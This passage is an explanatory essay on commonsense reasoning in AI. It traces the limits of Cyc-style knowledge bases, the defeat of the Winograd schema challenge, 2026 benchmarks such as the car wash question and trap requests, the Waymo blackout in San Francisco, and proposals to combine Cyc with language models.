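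Poor coverage held back knowledge bases, but it is much less of a problem for language models because nobody has to write an entry for each situation. A network that has learned from sentences about mold, blueberries and soda can predict that someone who finds a bottle of moldy blueberry soda will pour it away, even if that phrase never appeared in its training text. COMET made similar predictions about everyday events. Models still get less training on rare situations than on common ones, so the long tail remains a problem.

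Unstated knowledge looked like a bigger difficulty, but text contains many traces of what its writers leave out. Lenat and Marcus pointed out that a web search for whether people believe cats can breathe returns millions of pages about related questions but none that answers this one, because everyone takes the answer for granted. When they asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, it answered wrongly. However, if a cat in a story is trapped in an airtight box, its owner hurries, and predicting this requires something like the fact that cats breathe. By 2021, GPT-3 had already written millions of commonsense inferences of the kind that writers leave unstated, and raters accepted most of them.

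Language models also determine relevance differently. Most are transformers, networks that calculate, for each word, how strongly to draw on each of the words before it. They learn to do this in training, so nobody writes rules about what is relevant. The amount of calculation per word depends on the size of the network and the length of the text, not on the number of facts that might apply. This avoids the branching searches that slowed Cyc down, but the model may still draw on the wrong words.

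Exceptions don't need separate rules either. The word "penguin" in a sentence makes "flew" less likely, so nobody has to write an axiom that cancels the rule that birds fly. But nobody can open the model and correct the rule when it goes wrong.

### The Winograd schema challenge

Hector Levesque proposed a test in 2010 that was supposed to require commonsense knowledge. He named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a pair of sentences about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit. The test's best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Readers take "it" to mean the trophy, but if we change "large" to "small", they take it to mean the suitcase.

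Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, with a pronoun that refers to something different in each. The program sees one of the two, chosen at random, so a trick such as always picking the nearest noun will be right only half the time. "The Winograd Schema Challenge" also tries to exclude sentences that word associations could solve. It rules out a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

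According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), Davis wrote most of the schemas himself, at about three an hour. Organizers ran the challenge as a competition only once, in 2016. Six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems, and the best got 58 percent right. Most of the others used handwritten knowledge, but their developers had entered only what the published examples required, and these systems did no better than chance on new examples.

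In 2018, systems built on the language model BERT still did no better on one version of the test than always giving the most common answer. But in May 2019 Kocijan's group reached 72.5 percent on a standard set of 273 sentences, and in November another group reached 90.1 percent. Both groups took a language model trained on large amounts of ordinary text and trained it further on similar puzzles.

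Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the test with Levesque, co-wrote the 2022 assessment without him. They concluded that the challenge was natural for people and easy to score but had failed as "an adequate test of commonsense reasoning abilities". One reason was that word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, such as one in which a tree crashes through a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. Some of the test material might also have appeared in the training text. More fundamentally, a model might connect size with fitting when it resolves a pronoun but not when it plans how to pack a suitcase.

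Other researchers had raised the same objection before any system came close to passing the test, so the test's makers did not invent it after a machine passed. Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in a 2011 email that engineers would find clever ways to resolve pronouns without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues also admitted that they had wrongly assumed a machine would have to solve the puzzles the way they imagined people did.

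The result counts against Lenat's claim that a program needs handwritten common sense before it can learn by reading. These programs started with none and learned to solve pronoun puzzles mostly by reading.

Kocijan and colleagues suggested replacing short puzzles with larger tasks, such as answering open questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now do both routinely. Doubts remain about how reliably they use what they have learned, and a question that spread online in early 2026 showed the problem clearly.

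### Walking to the car wash

A Mastodon user named Kevin told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), all four recommended walking. The post drew 943 comments on the forum Hacker News, where some readers connected the mistake with the frame problem.

In Opper AI's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (2026), 42 of the models recommended walking when asked once. They typically explained that 50 meters is a short distance and that walking saves fuel. Only five were consistently right when the company repeated the question.

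Newer models have mostly done better. In one later run by Opper AI, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 recommended driving, because the car has to be at the car wash. In another Opper AI run, Claude Opus 4.8 also chose driving, but GPT-5.5 chose walking. The blogger chorrocks found in *The Carwash Test, Part II* that every GPT model tested failed with "thinking" (writing out some reasoning before answering) switched off, and that all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on.

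We can no longer learn much from a correct answer, because the question is famous. Claude Fable 5 even called it "a classic trick question". Correct answers were also ambiguous from the start, since a model might recommend driving because it has taken into account that the car must be there, or only because it tends to favor driving.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities by measuring how strongly seven models preferred walking at distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. It did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where the car isn't needed. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement should prefer driving at every distance on the trip that needs the car.

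None of the seven models worked this way. Their preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips, and the need to bring the car only shifted the whole preference curve toward driving. Six models recommended walking to a nearby car wash and switched to driving at distances between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got the original question right, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away.

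Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a tiny edit removes the hidden requirement. For example, a couch is too heavy to carry, but if we replace "couch" with "lamp", the requirement disappears and the easier option becomes the sensible one. They scored each model on how much its choice depended on the requirement:

```
selectivity = p(cautious choice | requirement applies)
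            − p(cautious choice | requirement removed)
```

A perfect score is 1, and a model that always makes the cautious choice scores 0. The table shows scores for four of the ten models and for the people who checked the questions.

| | Cautious choice when needed | Cautious choice when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.816 |
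| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.410 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 would have ranked first, with a perfect score, on a test that asked only about couches. But the pairs show that it also applied the requirement in many cases where there was none. McCarthy had the same difficulty with default rules. The best model did about as well as people, however, so the difficulty isn't inherent in language models. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which most raters agreed.

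### Having knowledge and using it

The models may make mistakes because they lack a piece of knowledge or because they have it and don't use it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which, using 1,145 requests involving plans that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, lighting a cigarette lighter 50 meters underwater, or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each request includes numbers that could prompt the model to start calculating.

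The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8 percent of the time, and eight of the others scored below 30 percent. The models did worse when requests contained more numbers. Some detected the problem but helped anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44 percent of cases and avoided the trap in 27.1 percent.

Wu and colleagues asked four of the models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, using cases in which the models had noticed the problem but complied. Each model gave a sound answer more than 90 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that the models had the relevant common sense but that the wording of the tasks suppressed it.

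That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it for only some of the failures. The researchers retested only cases in which a model had shown some awareness of the problem, so it isn't surprising that the model could state the fact. They did not retest cases in which a model complied without objecting, where the knowledge might have been missing. Claude Opus 4.6 complied without objecting in 41.1 percent of all cases, about three times as often as it noticed the problem but complied anyway.

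Another result is harder to explain by missing knowledge. Wu and colleagues instructed two models to check first whether a task was physically possible, and both improved substantially. The instruction added no facts about objects such as spoons or umbrellas, and only changed how the models used knowledge they already had.

But such instructions can fail when they are combined with others. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 attempts when its only instructions were to reason in a particular structured way. When those instructions were part of a longer set written for a commercial product, it was right in none of 20 attempts with one version and six of 20 with another.

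These experiments tested models from mid-2026 or earlier, and Wu and colleagues chose requests that exposed failures. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a model would make such mistakes in ordinary use.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

By late 2026 the leading models could answer most easy questions, but not every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. A group was included only if at least three out of four people solved its original question and at least one language model got it wrong.

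The researchers asked each model every question six times. They then estimated how often it would answer all four variants correctly in four attempts each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. If *c* of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is:

```
C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)
```

Here C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things out of n. A variant with five right answers out of six gets 5/15, or one third. The score for a group is the product of the results for its four variants, so one mistake in 24 answers lowers it from 100 to 33 percent. The table shows the five best models, and its last three columns break down the score for 16 right answers by subject.

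| Model | One attempt | All 16 right | Math and procedures | Reasoning and language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 83.7% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 83.7% | 69.9% |

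On average, the models answered 85.8 percent of the questions correctly in all 16 attempts. People find these questions easy, but they make mistakes too. Individual raters got 90.8 percent of the original questions right, a lower score than any of these models got in one attempt. If a person's mistakes were independent, that accuracy would produce 16 right answers in a row only about 21 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions repeatedly, so there is no human score to compare with the models' 85.8 percent.

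Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers from all 18 models. The most common of these errors was misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture, followed by miscounting. People found the vision questions easiest and did worst on the math and reasoning questions, while the models did best at math.

Reasoning for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort cut its score for 16 right answers from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on math and procedures, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on vision. A model that has misread a picture reasons from the wrong starting point, however carefully it proceeds. A robot waiter, for example, can apply its knowledge about dirty glasses only if it sees the cockroach in the glass.

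In about 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, or accepted a false premise. For example, it gave the textbook answer to a riddle after someone changed the detail that the answer depended on. This resembles the car wash mistake because the model gave the usual response despite a detail that should have ruled it out.

Kelly and colleagues argue that the best models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they nearly always get at least one of the 16 answers in a group right. That is a weak test, since a model could pass it while failing three of the four variants every time. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts. The rest came from questions that it sometimes got right, which suggests unreliability rather than missing knowledge.

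The exam is also only partly about common sense. Just four of the 136 groups are classified as commonsense and physical reasoning. Every question includes a clear request for an answer, so the exam doesn't test whether a model would notice a problem that nobody had pointed out.

### Dark signals in San Francisco

San Francisco's power failure in December 2025 was an unplanned test of open-world competence for Waymo's robotaxis. A backlog of confirmation requests delayed some of them at dark traffic signals. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, described videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

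Waymo said it had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was smaller, and was still adapting them to its current size. Each request for advice at a confusing intersection was reasonable by itself. But a person waiting for a reply on a dark street might guess that everyone else was calling too, and would then go ahead carefully or pull over.

Waymo's response was sensible, but much of the common sense in it came from its staff, who made the decisions that required a view of the whole situation. City officials were urging residents to stay off the streets, so Waymo paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in stages. Human drivers also had trouble that day, and police had to direct traffic at some intersections.

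Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about regional power failures so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. That should help in the next power failure, but it's less clear whether it would help in other emergencies. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University said regulators should demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

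Such proof would be hard to provide, because a simulated earthquake tests only what its designers thought to include. Waymo could instead test whether its cars respond well when their usual sources of help fail, whatever the cause. A car that stopped relying on a quick reply once it had waited a long time would be better prepared for both an earthquake and a power failure.

### Was more knowledge enough?

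Language models can be read as evidence that Lenat and Feigenbaum were right about how much knowledge mattered but wrong about how to get it. The Winograd results fit this reading well. Scores rose from chance level to about 90 percent in little more than a year, using models that had no goals of their own, no memory of past experiences and no special component for common sense.

Another reading gives more credit to how people train and use the models. A language model's context, the text it works from, can include a goal, a history of events and the result of the last step. Brachman and Levesque complained that only the person using an inference engine kept track of all this. Developers who run a model as an agent also put it in a loop where it acts, sees the result and chooses its next action. The grocery car's context could include the five-minute wait, the date, the sound of a band and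 the shopping list, and the loop would let the car check whether a detour was working.

The best evidence for this second reading comes from comparisons in which the model's weights stay the same. The GPT models did much better on the car wash question with thinking switched on. Telling models to check whether a task was possible helped them avoid traps, and agents working on computer tasks recovered most of their lost performance when told what had changed. Because the weights were the same in each comparison, a difference in stored knowledge can't explain the improvement.

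Lenat and Feigenbaum could have replied that a rule such as "first check whether the task is possible" is itself a piece of knowledge, but having the rule available didn't ensure that a model applied it. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the instruction that most explicitly forced a model to give a verdict on whether the task was possible helped the least of the three they tried. They suspected that models sometimes wrote the verdict as a formality and then ignored it. The structured instructions for the car wash question likewise lost most of their effect in a longer prompt.

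Brachman and Levesque asked whether a machine could learn how to use its knowledge or whether designers would have to build in that ability. So far, the answer seems to be some of both. The small model that trained on computer tasks with hidden changes learned part of this skill, but people designed the loop it acted in and chose the tasks it learned from.

Neither reading explains the results alone. Soar had a loop for choosing actions but little everyday knowledge, while the models that recommended walking had a great deal of knowledge but often failed to apply it. A language model's knowledge is also hard to separate from its habits of using it, because the same training produces both. For example, we can't remove what a model has learned about cars and leave its reasoning untouched.

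### Joining Cyc to a language model

Lenat and Marcus proposed in 2023 to combine the two approaches. They wanted to keep the fluency and breadth of language models while adding Cyc's explicit chains of reasoning. They described five ways in which the systems could work together:

- Cyc could look for arguments against what a language model says and reject false statements.
- Cyc could generate millions or billions of statements that people rarely write down, for developers to use as training text.
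- A language model could translate English into rough CycL, which Cyc would correct and add to its knowledge base.
- Cyc could draw further conclusions from a conversation and pass them to the language model.
- Cyc could supply the reasons for an answer and record where each one came from.

The closest thing to a test in the paper involved statistics rather than a language model. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had found many correlations between genetic mutations and diseases, but many were misleading. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each one. For example, a mutation might affect a protein, changing a chemical reaction that, several steps later, interfered with the patient's bones. The chain often predicted something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the patient records.

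This arrangement avoided one of Cyc's main weaknesses, its slow, unguided search for plausible causes. Cyc could explain a particular correlation far faster because the statistics had already narrowed the search. A language model could similarly propose answers to everyday questions for Cyc to check. If the model recommended walking to the car wash, Cyc could infer that the car would still be at home, unwashed, and reject the plan.

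Something similar already works in mathematics. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, with computer-verified proofs. A proof checker only has to confirm that each step follows, not find the proof or judge whether it is interesting, so a model can make many bad attempts as long as one of them passes.

Everyday plans are harder to check because the rules have exceptions. A car's owner normally has to drive it to the car wash, but can walk there if the car wash sends an employee to collect the car. A checker without that exception would reject a good plan, much as some language models applied requirements that weren't there. The language model also has to translate the situation into CycL without leaving out anything important. Newer models may do this much better than GPT-3 did, but correct reasoning from a bad translation would still give the wrong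 answer.

The 2026 experiments also change which parts of the proposal look most useful. Lenat and Marcus thought language models made mistakes partly because they lacked unstated knowledge, so they expected billions of extra statements to help. If a model can already explain that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, repeating that fact in its training text may add little. A check that made the model apply the fact before it answered would address the failure more directly.

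Such a check may come from a system other than Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* takes up the same list of requirements for trustworthy AI but criticizes Cyc as proprietary and complex. To find out whether handwritten knowledge still adds anything, researchers would have to compare a language model that uses Cyc with the same model checked by a second language model. Lenat and Marcus did not report such a comparison.
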